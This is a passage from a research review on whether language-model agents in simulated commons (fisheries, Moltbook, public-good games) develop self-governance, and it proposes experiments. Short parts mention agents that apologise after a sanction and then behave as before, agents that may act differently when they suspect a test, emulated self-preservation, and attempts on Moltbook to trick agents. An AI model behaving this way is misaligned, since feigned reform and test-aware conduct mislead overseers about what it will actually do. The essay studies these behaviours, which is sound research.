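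Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another without human oversight. The keyword method supports a more modest conclusion, because it can count agreement as a warning. A post that says "use a strong password" urges action but needs no correction, yet a reply agreeing that weak passwords are risky would count as a warning. There was only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts received none. The data do not show whether any agent followed the instructions in a post or stopped because of a warning. An individual model may also warn against unsafe commands by default, even if the community has no norm against them.

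*MoltNet* (2026) used a language model to judge whether groups of similar posts within a community followed a recognisable norm, and found at least one such group in 130 of 189 communities. It then examined reactions to a token-trading scheme whose users posted standardised commands, which spread into some communities. Among 60 communities that discussed the scheme but where these commands had not spread, 30 complained about it. *MoltNet* treats the complaints as evidence of enforcement across communities.

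The complaints, like John's rebuke to Luke in GovSim, carry no penalty. A community where the commands had not yet appeared also had no offender of its own to punish. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a more negative account of the network by Riegler and Gautam, who found coordinated networks of bots and attempts to trick agents among 19,802 posts.

It is uncertain how much of this behaviour is the agents' own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's human owner writes files that specify its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners differ in how detailed their orders are and how much freedom they leave the agent. People have also bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from humans imitating agents and that one person may control several agents. Ten complaints about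 a token could therefore reflect one owner's opinion.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. Agents left to run by themselves tend to check the site at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent directly makes its posts less regular. Of six topics that spread widely on the network, four either began with accounts that had irregular timing or declined sharply after the site restarted. The site's design had encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. None of the six, therefore, was clearly started by agents acting on their own.

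Irregular timing is only a clue, however. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may post off schedule because someone mentioned it, the site limited its requests or its owner's laptop shut down. It accepts that round-the-clock regularity is good evidence of automation. Checking for this regularity in Manik and Wang's data would help identify warnings that came from automated agents, but an agent that posts every half-hour may still be following its owner's instruction to warn others about unsafe commands.

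## Boundaries, local fit, dispute resolution, outside recognition and nesting

Researchers who work with language models have studied collective choice, monitoring and sanctions much more than Ostrom's other five principles. Computer scientists tested some of the five earlier, on agents that follow programmed rules or learn by trial and error. Their experiments help show what a good test with language models would need.

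### Six principles as program rules

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote Ostrom's first six principles as formal rules. Under their version of the first principle, for example, an agent joins only if it has applied and a gatekeeper admits it. They then built a simulation that let them switch the principles on one after another.

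Each institution starts with 100 members and 20 outsiders, and half of the outsiders take from the common pool illegally. The pool holds up to 10,000 units and refills at a rate that changes every 50 steps. Members ask for the units they want, and an agent called the head allocates them, either in queue order or by ration. Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 steps. The last column of the table shows the total the agents took from the pool, out of a possible 2,002 thousand units.

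| Members | Principles in force | What happened | Units taken (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | Boundaries | All collapsed at about step 140 | 597 |
| All obey | Boundaries and fit | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All obey | Boundaries, fit and collective choice | All lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half cheat | The same three | Four-fifths collapsed before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
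| Half cheat | Monitoring added | Very few collapsed, but well over half the members were expelled | 1,000 |
| Half cheat | Graduated sanctions added | None collapsed, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Half cheat | Appeals added | Very few collapsed, and still more members stayed | 1,581 |

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. This conclusion is too strong, because the first three principles were enough when all members obeyed. The success of graduated sanctions also depends on how the researchers programmed the offending agents, which can become more obedient after a penalty. Language-model agents might not respond that way.

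### Who may join and who stays out

The first principle requires a group to know who its members are and to keep others from taking the resource. GovSim's fishers had no say in whether the newcomer Luke joined them. The exile laws in Rehm's fishery removed members but admitted nobody. When agents in Emergence World voted to create a new resident, none appeared. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents must vote every round to remove somebody, but they win by shrinking the group, so their votes are weak evidence of whom they would want as a fellow member. Even Pitt and colleagues, who wrote rules for admission, fixed the membership at the start and let nobody join later.

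The clearest case of agents creating a boundary comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They trained twelve agents by trial and error to collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses all its apples stays bare for the rest of the game. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Hitting another agent earns no points and takes time away from collecting apples.

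At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games, the agents collected apples so well that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they got less than half as many as they had at random. From about the 1,500th game, they learned to hit their rivals with the beam, which left fewer agents collecting at any one time. The apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. Agents without the beam depleted the apples much more.

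When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. The others stripped most of the rest of the map. When all the agents had the beam, walls with a single entrance made exclusion easier and incomes less equal. If one walled area was richer than the rest, the agent that took an early lead stayed ahead.

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study could not bargain, so the result shows that exclusion can arise without agreement. But a territory that one agent defends is closer to private property than to Ostrom's first principle, under which a defined group shares the resource and excludes outsiders.

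Language-model agents sometimes treat insiders and outsiders differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, this history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points out of ten. The agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's label. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly. When Chen gave agents an invented history in which everyone had treated both groups equally, favouritism nearly disappeared.

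In one version of Chen's study, members could switch groups. They did not move to a richer group on their own, even when the move was free, though many agents running on weaker models accepted an invitation. But the groups had no shared resource to protect and never decided whether to admit anyone.

An experimenter could add that decision to a fishery. Rehm's standard lake can feed seven agents, so a group of five could safely admit two applicants but not a third. The experimenter would send applicants one at a time, each with a record of its catches elsewhere, and let the group decide how to respond. Giving applicants identical records but different group labels would show whether the agents judge conduct or group membership.

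Some applicants should be able to fish illegally if the group refuses them, because otherwise the group can keep its boundary without any effort. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, when the institution had boundaries and an allocation rule but checked only 1% of outsiders at each step, every trial collapsed early. When it checked 10%, a fifth of the trials lasted more than twice as long.

### The same rule in a different place

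A monitoring rule in Pitt and colleagues' simulation shows why rules should suit local conditions, which is Ostrom's second principle. At each step the monitor checks ten of the 100 members, using 50 units of the resource per check. The total of 500 units is about an eighth of the average amount members could take per step over a full run. When half of the members cheated, 70 of 100 institutions survived with this rule and none survived without it. When every member obeyed, the monitor used up so much of the resource that all 100 institutions collapsed.

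Studies have placed language-model groups in different conditions, but have seldom changed the conditions after a group settled on a rule. Gupta and colleagues ran villages on a fast-growing lake and a slow-growing one, but each village stayed on the same lake. Two of Rehm's three lakes shrank in the early rounds, before the groups had much chance to establish a rule that would need revising.

A better test would let a group settle on a limit and then move the group, with its memories and rules, to a lake where the fish multiply at a different rate. Suppose five GovSim agents have agreed to take ten tons each per month from a full lake of 100 tons. In the new lake, the fish left after each harvest increase by half instead of doubling, so the sustainable harvest is about 33 tons, or 6.7 tons each. If the agents keep their old limit, the stock falls to 75 tons and then 37.5, and they empty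 the lake in the third month. If the fish in the new lake triple instead, the old limit is safe but leaves a quarter of the sustainable catch unused.

The experimenter should not announce the new growth rate, because each agent could then calculate the new limit without consulting the others. A second group that starts on the new lake without a rule would show whether the old rule helped or hindered the group that moved. How the agents change the limit would also matter. If they revise it through the procedure they originally used, their institution can adapt, but it may not be able to if they just quietly reduce their own catches.

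Rules unrelated to local conditions can sometimes be useful too. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather 24 kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous but took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it, and agents without a rule never learned to avoid it. In other groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The program marked any agent that broke the taboo, and another agent could earn a net 15 points by punishing it. These groups learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the poison.

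Groups that also had a taboo against a harmless berry avoided the poison better than groups with only the useful taboo, and earned more in total during part of the training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing. Language models may not need this practice, because they can read a rule instead of learning it from being punished. The experimenters supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing, so the agents learned to enforce rules but did not create any.

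The second principle also requires that what users receive match what they contribute. Corneli (2016), in *An institutional approach to computational social creativity*, applies Ostrom's principles to creative software and remarks that this condition is meaningless if computers are not agents. If they are, a simulation can require them to give something up in order to contribute. For example, if a canal silts up unless agents spend part of their income on cleaning it, the group has to decide how much work each share of water requires. Törbel's cattle owners made a similar decision when they set labour and fees in proportion to the number of cattle each owned.

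### A hearing for a disputed fine

The sixth principle is that members should have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes. In Pitt and colleagues' version, a sanctioned agent can appeal to the head, who cancels the penalty if nobody has reported the agent in the previous 30 steps. Appeals kept more members in the institution, but because the monitor never made a mistake about who had taken what, they could only separate accidental offences from deliberate ones. The head also judged appeals against its own sanctions, whereas Valencia's water court excludes the syndic whose canal is involved.

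Language models have acted as judges in several systems. The judge in Wang and colleagues' simulated legal society receives the plaintiff's account, the law codes and some context, then gives a verdict and calculates compensation. Its input form has no separate place for the defendant's reply. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested models on real disputes from Polymarket, a prediction market, and found that their rulings closely matched the official outcomes. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a system that retrieves agents' records when they disagree, checks that nobody has altered them, and carries out the resulting penalty automatically. In each case, people designed the procedure and the agents had no part in choosing it.

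A hearing could change the outcome of Ostrom's two-herder game. An authority that judged each herder correctly seven times in ten left them in the dilemma. The chance of a fine was 0.7 for overgrazing and 0.3 for restraint, a difference of 0.4, and restraint is the better choice only if the difference is more than 0.5. Suppose a hearing clears two-thirds of the innocent herders who would otherwise be fined. The chance of a fine for restraint falls to 0.1, the difference rises to 0.6, and restraint becomes the better choice. But if the hearing also clears more than one in seven of the guilty herders who would otherwise be fined, the difference falls below 0.5 again. Charging for the hearing would make restraint even less attractive.

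An experimenter could test a hearing in a fishery by hiding the catches and giving the group monthly reports on each agent, one in ten of which is wrong. If agents overfish in a fifth of their decisions, about 31% of accusations based on these reports will be false. Agents that fish in the same part of the lake could see one another's catches and serve as witnesses.

The experimenter would vary the fee for a hearing and who judges it. An innocent agent has no immediate reason to pay five tons to contest a three-ton fine. The experimenter would mainly measure how much more often innocent agents win than guilty ones, and whether wrongly accused agents keep obeying the limit. In a harder version, the experimenter would provide no hearings and see whether the agents set them up.

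### An authority that can overrule the group

Under the seventh principle, the government does not contest users' right to make their own rules. Most of the simulated groups meet this condition by default, because no outside authority could cancel their agreements. Pitt and colleagues say they treat the principle as satisfied for this reason.

Their simulation includes an outsider that chooses between the queue and the ration when members cannot vote. Only a fifth of institutions lasted long under the outsider, compared with all of them when members voted. But the outsider chose by the same method as the members and differed in reviewing its choice only once every 50 steps, while members voted at every step. The result therefore supports frequent revision, and an outsider that reviewed the rule as often as members did might have done equally well.

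Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer when they let a corrupt system reverse most rulings and new laws that favoured the labourers, who then filed fewer lawsuits. However, the labourers had not written those laws. The checker in Rehm's fishery can reject the fishers' laws, but its criteria are fixed, and the fishers can choose any limit that meets them.

A direct test would add a fisheries ministry to a group that makes its own rules, and compare four versions:

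- The ministry accepts whatever limit the group chooses.
- The ministry cancels the group's limit but reissues exactly the same one in its own name.
- The ministry imposes a single limit on several lakes that grow at different rates.
- The ministry cancels a third of the group's decisions at random.

If agents obey their own limit less when the ministry reissues it, their compliance depends on who made the rule. If they obey less only under the single limit for every lake, the likely reason is that it does not suit their lake. Cancelling agents' rules at random would show whether they stop proposing rules when they cannot count on them lasting. The program should not enforce any of the limits automatically, because agents need to be able to disobey.

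### Hundreds of agents and layered groups

Ostrom's eighth principle applies to large systems, where small units sit inside bigger ones and each has its own tasks. Most simulated groups of language-model agents have been small, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and turn them into code, which made large groups practical. They asked for half of the strategies to put the group first ("Collective") and half to put the agent first ("Selfish"). The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

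In the commons game, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy agent takes its whole share. A full stock recovers completely if everyone shows restraint and disappears permanently if everyone is greedy. A single greedy agent reduces the next round's stock to 84% of full in a group of four, but only to 99% in a group of 64. Either greedy agent doubles its own harvest for that round, but the one in the larger group suffers much less of the damage.

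Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of a more successful user. On a scale from the worst possible total harvest (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four reached 91% and groups of 64 reached 15%. Collective strategies made up 56% of the population when groups had four members and 19% when they had 64. One reason is that random groups of four sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of the users are Collective, this happens in one out of sixteen groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64.

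Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size, while Gemini's reached only about 50% with 64 members. Adding agents makes restraint harder but does not test nesting, because none of these groups contained smaller units with their own members, rules or share of the resource. All 256 agents drew on one stock as individuals.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to a layered organisation. Thirty language-model agents could hand over authority to centres, which became more efficient as they grew but could exploit their members. Several centres repeatedly formed, but their membership kept changing because larger centres attracted agents by sharing fees, while exploitation drove agents away. By design, the model includes no particular resource.

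This arrangement is polycentric, a term that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses for governance that emerges from several independent participants instead of one central authority. Polycentric governance need not be nested, since independent centres can exist side by side without a higher layer. Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) addresses layers through an equation that separates the effects of competition between groups from those of competition within them, but it is a theory of firms and other organisations and does not show how language-model agents would behave.

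Layers of governance would be useful if several villages shared a river. Suppose 90 units of water a month flow past three villages of five agents each, and the villages upstream take theirs first. The first two villages could take 45 units each, divide them equally among their own members, and leave the third with nothing, all without breaking a village rule. Swiss villages that shared a pasture without any rules above the village level had a similar problem. An experimenter could compare four ways of governing the river.

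| Arrangement | Who sets each village's share | Who sets each agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate villages | Nobody | Each village |
| One assembly | All 15 agents | All 15 agents |
| Council only | Delegates from the villages | The same delegates |
| Nested | Delegates from the villages | Each village |

All four arrangements have the same number of agents and the same amount of water, so if the nested villages did better than the single assembly, the total number of agents could not explain it. Halfway through, a drought could cut the flow to 45 units. The council would then have to reduce each village's share to about 15, and each village would have to decide how to divide it, perhaps by giving more to members whose crops were closest to failing. The experimenter supplies the council in this design. Another version would only let the villages send messages to one another, so they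 would have to create any council themselves.

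## Whether agents invent institutions or recall them

GovSim's fishers agreed on catch limits, and the agents in Rehm's fishery wrote laws that matched membership to what the lake could feed. These rules may not be enough to show that self-governance emerged, because language models learn from text that includes Hardin's pasture example, Ostrom's principles and, for newer models, probably the GovSim papers. An agent may recall a sensible rule rather than work it out, and the transcript could look the same either way.

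### A quota the model may have read about

Researchers have argued this point most directly over a simpler experiment, the naming game. Two agents at a time each pick a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names match and losing 50 if they don't. A team led by Ariel Flint Ashery found that groups of language-model agents settled on one shared name without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's description to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing published findings.

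In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that no name is better than another, so agents cannot have learned from training which to choose. When asked whether they faced one partner or a whole population, every model assumed one partner. Always repeating the first name that worked would be a good strategy with one partner, but it would hinder agreement in a large group, where different pairs start with different names. Small committed minorities also overturned established names, which is hard to explain if agents were following a solution they already knew.

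This defence is weaker for a fishery, where the sustainable harvest is a single number that a model can have learned in advance. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that recall may spoil some experiments. When they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other can reject it, most models answered that they had relied on the literature.

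The form of an institution is somewhat arbitrary, like a name, because more than one form can work. Alicante's irrigators auctioned water and Valencia's took turns, and both systems lasted. If several groups of agents running on the same model divided the catch in different ways, and each group then defended its own method, recall of a standard answer would explain less of their behavior.

### Borrowing a rule that fits

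People also build on institutions that others supplied, as Valencia's irrigators and Alanya's fishers did. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts. Ostrom did not require a community to have thought of its rules first. A recalled quota can therefore still be self-governance, but recall undermines the claim that the agents invented it. It then matters whether the agents can tell when a borrowed rule fits. Villagers learn this from their harvests. An equal quota happens to suit GovSim's lake, so adopting one there doesn't show that the agents can tell.

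Recall cannot explain everything either. Punishment famously raises contributions among people, yet the small models in the punishment games mostly failed to reproduce this result. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that models retrieve the theoretical solution to well-known games and fall back on other patterns from training only in unfamiliar ones. This fits poorly with the high contributions in public-good games, where the theoretical solution is to contribute nothing.

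### Changing the story and changing the answer

One way to test for recall is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes models playing disguised games, including tic-tac-toe rewritten as a game about a magic square. The models played these about as well as the originals, which the paper attributes to reasoning during play. But they often named the hidden game in their reasoning, so they could also have recognised it and recalled how to play. Barrie and Törnberg had expected disguises to fail for this reason.

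Changing the resource while keeping the arithmetic the same is more informative. GPT-4-turbo groups did far better in GovSim's fishery than in its pasture. In Curvo and colleagues' version with household rubbish, eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. An agent that only did the calculation would perform equally well in both, so the story evidently affects performance. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Housework is also familiar, though, so this result does not rule out recall. Gupta and colleagues hid the growth formula, which prevents agents from recalling the right number but not the idea of a quota.

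The best test of whether agents invent institutions or recall them is a situation where the familiar answer is wrong. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game about preventing a shared disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with a probability that the experimenters set.

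A player who pays an equal share of 20 units keeps the other 20, provided the others pay too. If nobody pays, each player risks losing all 40. At a 10% risk, players who don't pay keep 36 units on average, which is better than paying. At a 90% risk they keep 4, which is much worse. The two options are equal at a 50% risk, and with no risk a payment gains nothing.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. The table shows the average payment per agent. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

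| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A very cautious player might pay to remove a 10% risk, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk. The models had the relevant knowledge. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which strategy earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet paid the same amounts as before.

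In GovSim, ten tons each is both the best answer and an equal share, so agents that choose it may have worked it out or may have followed a habit of splitting things equally. An experimenter could find out which by restocking the lake to 100 tons every month, however much the agents catch, and telling them so. Taking less would then save no fish, so agents that still took ten tons each would be following the habit.

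### Goals supplied by the prompt

In a paper from November 2026, Anagnou and Salge ask what would count as a norm among machines, without assuming that machines think like people. On their definition, a shared behaviour is a norm only if members of a group keep it going by rewarding or penalising one another. That requires a stake, something the agents act as if they care about. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different behaviours. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, that is not a norm, because the landscape explains it.

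Their main criticism of existing experiments is that the prompt gives agents their goal, typically to maximise points or units, and the outcome then follows largely from the payoffs. Laboratory experiments on people fix payoffs too, but researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about the equivalent for language models. The criticism applies to GovSim, which tells agents to optimise their long-run income, so an agent that avoids overfishing the lake is competently following its instructions.

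Models may also have stakes that come from training, which Anagnou and Salge call "emulated" stakes. In one experiment they discuss, models often abandoned correct answers to agree with a unanimous but wrong group, although nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. They propose looking for such stakes by comparing prompts that state a payoff with prompts that leave the model to decide what matters. In a fishery simulation, the second kind of prompt could omit the price of fish and the income goal, and tell agents only that they live beside the lake.

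GovSim's ten-ton limit might not qualify as a norm under this definition. GPT-4o groups overfished far more often without the group chat, so talking helped maintain restraint, though removing the chat took away information as well as social pressure. The requirement that similar groups can settle on different behaviours is harder to meet, because the fish's growth rate largely determines the limit.

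### Friends and enemies on the same lake

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) shows how much a few sentences of prompt can matter. The experimenters kept GovSim's lake and rules the same but told the fishers how they related to one another. For example, John's prompt might rate his attitude towards Kate as 1, the most affectionate, and towards Jack as −1, the most hostile. Other versions described trust, or influence over each other's decisions.

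The study scores each group out of 100, mostly for survival and for avoiding excessive catches. For groups of three, the table shows the score when all relationships were positive minus the score when all were negative, with five runs in each condition.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
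| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the twelve differences are clearly above zero. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude and influence, which could be chance.

Positive relationships did not always raise scores above those of agents with no relationships in their prompts. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 agents scored about the same in both conditions, which suggests that hostile relationships lowered scores more than friendly ones raised them. Telling agents that everyone was neutral led to lower scores than saying nothing about relationships in 11 of 12 comparisons. Perhaps the models act as if there is some goodwill unless the prompt rules it out.

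These results weaken the case that the agents discovered the benefits of restraint. The prompt also told them to consider the relationships in every decision, so part of the effect comes from following that instruction. But an agent with hostile neighbours does have some reason to expect overfishing and to fish first. Cleaver found in Nkayi that human cooperation also depends on relationships, but people there had built theirs over years.

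### When every fisher is the same model

Most of these groups consist of copies of one model, which makes some problems easier and others harder. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told agents in a single prisoner's dilemma how similar their partner was to them. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Many reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. Agents that reason this way can cooperate without monitoring or sanctions, but Ostrom's villagers could hardly have relied on such reasoning. Similarity did not lead every model to cooperate, and it was much less effective with more than two players.

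A model does not reliably cooperate more when it is told that it is playing with itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) falsely told agents in a public-good game that their partner was the same model. When both players had instructions to favour the common good, contributions fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of ten. When both had selfish instructions, contributions rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points according to the results table, though one sentence in the text describes a fall. With reworded prompts, both effects mostly shrank to less than a point.

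Copies have more trouble when they need to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play games without communicating. The agents did well when both had to pick the same action, but several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when they had to pick different ones. *Theory of Scene* calls a related problem the "symmetry trap". In its experiments, two agents had to collect different balls but kept reaching for the same one, even when one agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

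An equal harvest limit requires the same thing of everyone, so it is the easiest kind of rule for copies of a model to agree on. Guard duty and turns at a canal require members to do different things at the same time. Alanya's fishers solved this problem by drawing lots. Agents that can talk could do the same, but their success with an equal harvest limit doesn't show that they would.

Agents that succeed with copies of the same model may also fail in mixed groups. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because the Qwen agent usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had left no margin for a shortfall.

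### Twelve months and no lasting loss

Ostrom's institutions outlived their founders, but in a typical twelve-month GovSim run, the same five agents stay throughout. An experimenter could replace one agent every two months with a newcomer that has no memory of the group. After ten months, none of the founders would be left, and any surviving rule would have passed from one member to another. The newcomers would need to run on different models, or the rules would need to be unfamiliar, because a new copy of the same model might otherwise recall the same quota without learning it from the group.

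Running the simulation for longer would bring other problems, since a group that cooperates for twelve rounds may not do so for a hundred. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes repeated dilemmas in which agents knew that another round was very likely, typically 99%. It reports that when the experimenters let agents see more past rounds, the agents' intention to cooperate weakened.

The agents also have little to lose. A farmer at Castellón could lose a year's crop, while a simulated fisher that starves stops receiving prompts. Anagnou and Salge hold that language models have no stake in their own continuation, though they can act as if they had one. In a simulation they cite, agents learned that they would die if their energy ran out, and many then abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone. But such concern can be fragile, as one sentence praising sacrifice made Rehm's agents much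 more willing to vote for their own exile.

Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then behave as before. A study of punishment should therefore measure the agent's next catch and not count an apology as evidence of reform.

### Signs that agents notice the experiment

Recognising a game is different from recognising that someone is running a test. Models can name the games when asked, which is good evidence that they recognise them. Some prompts even include the name, such as "You are participating in a public goods game". Huynh and colleagues removed the name of their game, along with words such as "must" and "disaster", and most models still contributed about the same amount, so the name alone does not explain how much they gave.

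There is little evidence that models play differently because they notice someone behind the game. In Long and Teplica's games, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked that "the human" had repeated the rules and wondered why. It mentioned a human 53 times, in 35 of 18,000 rounds, and only when the prompt had told it that it was playing against itself. These remarks show that the model was occasionally aware of a person, but not that this changed how it played.

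An agent might restrain itself because it suspects it is being tested and expects researchers to approve. To check for this, an experimenter could build the shared resource into an ordinary task. For example, agents writing software could share a computing budget that replenishes more slowly as it runs down, with instructions that don't mention a lake, a village or fair sharing. If the agents did not restrain themselves in this setting, the fishing results would be weak evidence of how agents treat shared resources in practice.

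### What a simulation can do that a village cannot

Experiments with agents can show which rule made the difference, at least for the models tested, because researchers can control the conditions and repeat the runs. Nobody can rerun Törbel's history without the rule of 1517, and few human cases have complete records. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of game, cooperation mechanism and model three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. Huynh and colleagues changed the level of risk in eleven steps and kept everything else the same. In Rehm's fishery, an experimenter can alter the vote, the checker or the enforcement separately.

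Some of the limits above also matter less if the aim is to predict how agents behave rather than to learn about people. Kundu and colleagues point out that interacting agents already often run on the same model. Copies of a model trained on Ostrom's work are a poor substitute for fifteenth-century irrigators, but they may be quite similar to the agents that will share computing power or a budget.

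Simulations could test the recall objection directly. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem nearly insoluble without strict control over training data, but a company that trains its own models has that control. It could train two otherwise identical models, one without any text about the commons, and test both in the same lake simulation.
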